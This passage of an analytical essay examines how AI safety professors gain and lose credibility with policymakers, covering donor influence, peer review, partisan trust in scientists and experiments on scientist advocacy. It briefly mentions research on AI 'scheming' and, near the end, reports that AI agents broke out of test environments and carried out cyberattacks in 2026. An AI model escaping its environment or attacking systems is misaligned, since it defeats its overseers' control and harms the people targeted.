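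In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico said the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, possibly at the expense of other worries. Fortune (2023) described this influence as covert.

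One critic, Deborah Raji, thought a system of government licences for AI would benefit Open Philanthropy's network, because only a few large companies could meet the requirements. According to The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*, Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that Open Philanthropy was separate from Horizon, the organisation that ran the fellowship, and denied having a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows, though he said Horizon had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

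In donors' defence, they tend to fund people who already share their concerns and who might well say the same things with someone else's money. Recipients can also criticise their funders, as Transformer did when it questioned the field's dependence on a few donors. Companies also judge their critics by who funds them. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google cast doubt on a campaign group's research because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded the group.

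But a donor can influence what people say without asking for anything. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Washington researcher who spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding complained that policymakers were coming to take existential risk from AI for granted, often with little evidence. Nobody knows how many others keep quiet for the same reason, or whether a donor would really have punished them, but the fear alone can make a field look more united than it is.

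A tenured professor can ignore that fear more easily than most, but only if the university pays the salary. Someone whose students and laboratory depend on renewing a grant from one donor still has a lot to lose. A funder that wants a credible professor could therefore endow the post permanently, which would give it much less power over the holder than a series of short grants would.

Safety researchers may now have more funders to choose from. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to pay for research. Having more funders should make it easier to criticise any one donor. But a professor who depends on a ministry for funding may hesitate to criticise its AI policy.

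### What approval from other experts proves

A good publication record shows that other researchers respect someone's work, but it shows little about that person's judgement of AI's effects on society. Casper and colleagues cite Birhane and others' analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The values expressed in those papers were overwhelmingly about how well systems performed, and far less often about users' rights or ethical principles. A researcher could become eminent in machine learning without having to think hard about harm.

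Safety research also has weaknesses. In the pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found no independent verification. Only four papers reported worst-case results or tests against deliberate attacks, and only one met the standard for transparency and disclosure.

Friendly reviewers may miss mistakes too. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with ape-language studies from about 50 years ago. They noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers on scheming and already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon. They feared that such people would read too much into signs of misbehaviour, though they took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it. Professors outside the group would be useful reviewers because they have less reason to hope for a particular result.

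### Trust in scientists and universities by party

*Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans trust scientists less than they did before the COVID-19 pandemic. In the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 88 per cent of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 66 per cent of Republicans.

The gap is wider for universities. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of Democrats and 26 per cent of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education. The two polls used different scales, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a Republican audience may trust a speaker introduced as a scientist more than one introduced as a professor.

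These polls cover the public, and legislators may think differently about particular subjects. State legislators from both parties ranked academics and think tanks highly in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues. AI also doesn't divide the parties as clearly as climate change does, although it could come to.

Political divisions also affect which research reaches lawmakers. According to Tran and colleagues, Furnas and others found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different scientific papers, with only 5 per cent of the papers cited by both sides. This suggests that a professor can become a standard source for one party and remain almost unknown to the other. The figure alone doesn't measure distrust, because two committees with different priorities would cite different research even if they trusted the same scientists.

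Governments also disagree about what makes evidence credible. In 2021 the Biden administration told federal agencies to base decisions on the best available science and data. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew that memorandum and ordered agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. The newer standard could be awkward for safety researchers who study closed models, because outsiders often can't repeat their experiments.

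### Whether advocacy damages credibility

Professors who worry about AI often want to recommend policies as well as describe risks, and some fear that this will make them look less objective. Kotcher and colleagues tested for this effect in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), an experiment with 1,235 American adults. Each person read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from reporting a finding to supporting a specific policy.

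The scientist's credibility was lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. He lost none by calling for limits on carbon emissions from coal power stations, an equally specific recommendation. The content of the recommendation therefore seems to have mattered more than the fact that he made one. None of the posts damaged trust in climate scientists as a group.

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) studied how the scientific journal's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president affected trust in the journal and in scientists. Zhang showed some of about 4,000 Americans a message about the endorsement and compared their answers with those of people who had not seen it. Trump supporters who saw it trusted Nature much less, requested far fewer of its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less.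 Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

The two results are compatible. Kotcher and colleagues tested a scientist who gave an opinion on his own subject, while Nature took sides in an election. Zhang also looked separately at the people most likely to object, and an average across all participants can hide their reactions. A safety professor who supports a law on testing AI models is probably closer to Kotcher's scientist, and one who endorses a candidate because of AI is probably closer to Nature. Neither experiment involved AI or policymakers, so this comparison is an educated guess.

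Advocacy may also look partisan when the professor doesn't intend it to. If only one party supports a bill, a professor who campaigns for it may lose the other party's trust. Speaking to both parties before the bill becomes a party issue would reduce that risk, and so would publicly criticising a proposal from the side that usually agrees with the professor.

### Whether using credibility spends it

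Both experiments measured reactions to a single message, while a prominent professor may issue warnings for years. People could get used to the warnings, or start to see the professor as a campaigner whose opinion they already know. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the roughly 400 signatories of an October 2026 open letter calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Both had already signed several such appeals, so politicians probably learned little from their names alone.

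Bengio does not appear to have lost his access to governments because of his advocacy. After backing a pause and SB 1047, he still spoke to the Security Council and attracted public money for LawZero in 2026. He may have lost credibility with people who opposed those proposals, and a less famous professor might not have recovered so easily. It also helped him that AI agents broke out of their test environments and carried out cyberattacks in 2026, which made his earlier warnings look more reasonable.

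A professor who predicts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 will have less credibility in 2028 if it hasn't, even with people who agreed with the professor about policy. Giving a probability and explaining what would change it offers some protection, though journalists may leave out the qualifications. New hires have the most reason to be careful because they have no long record to offset a conspicuous mistake.
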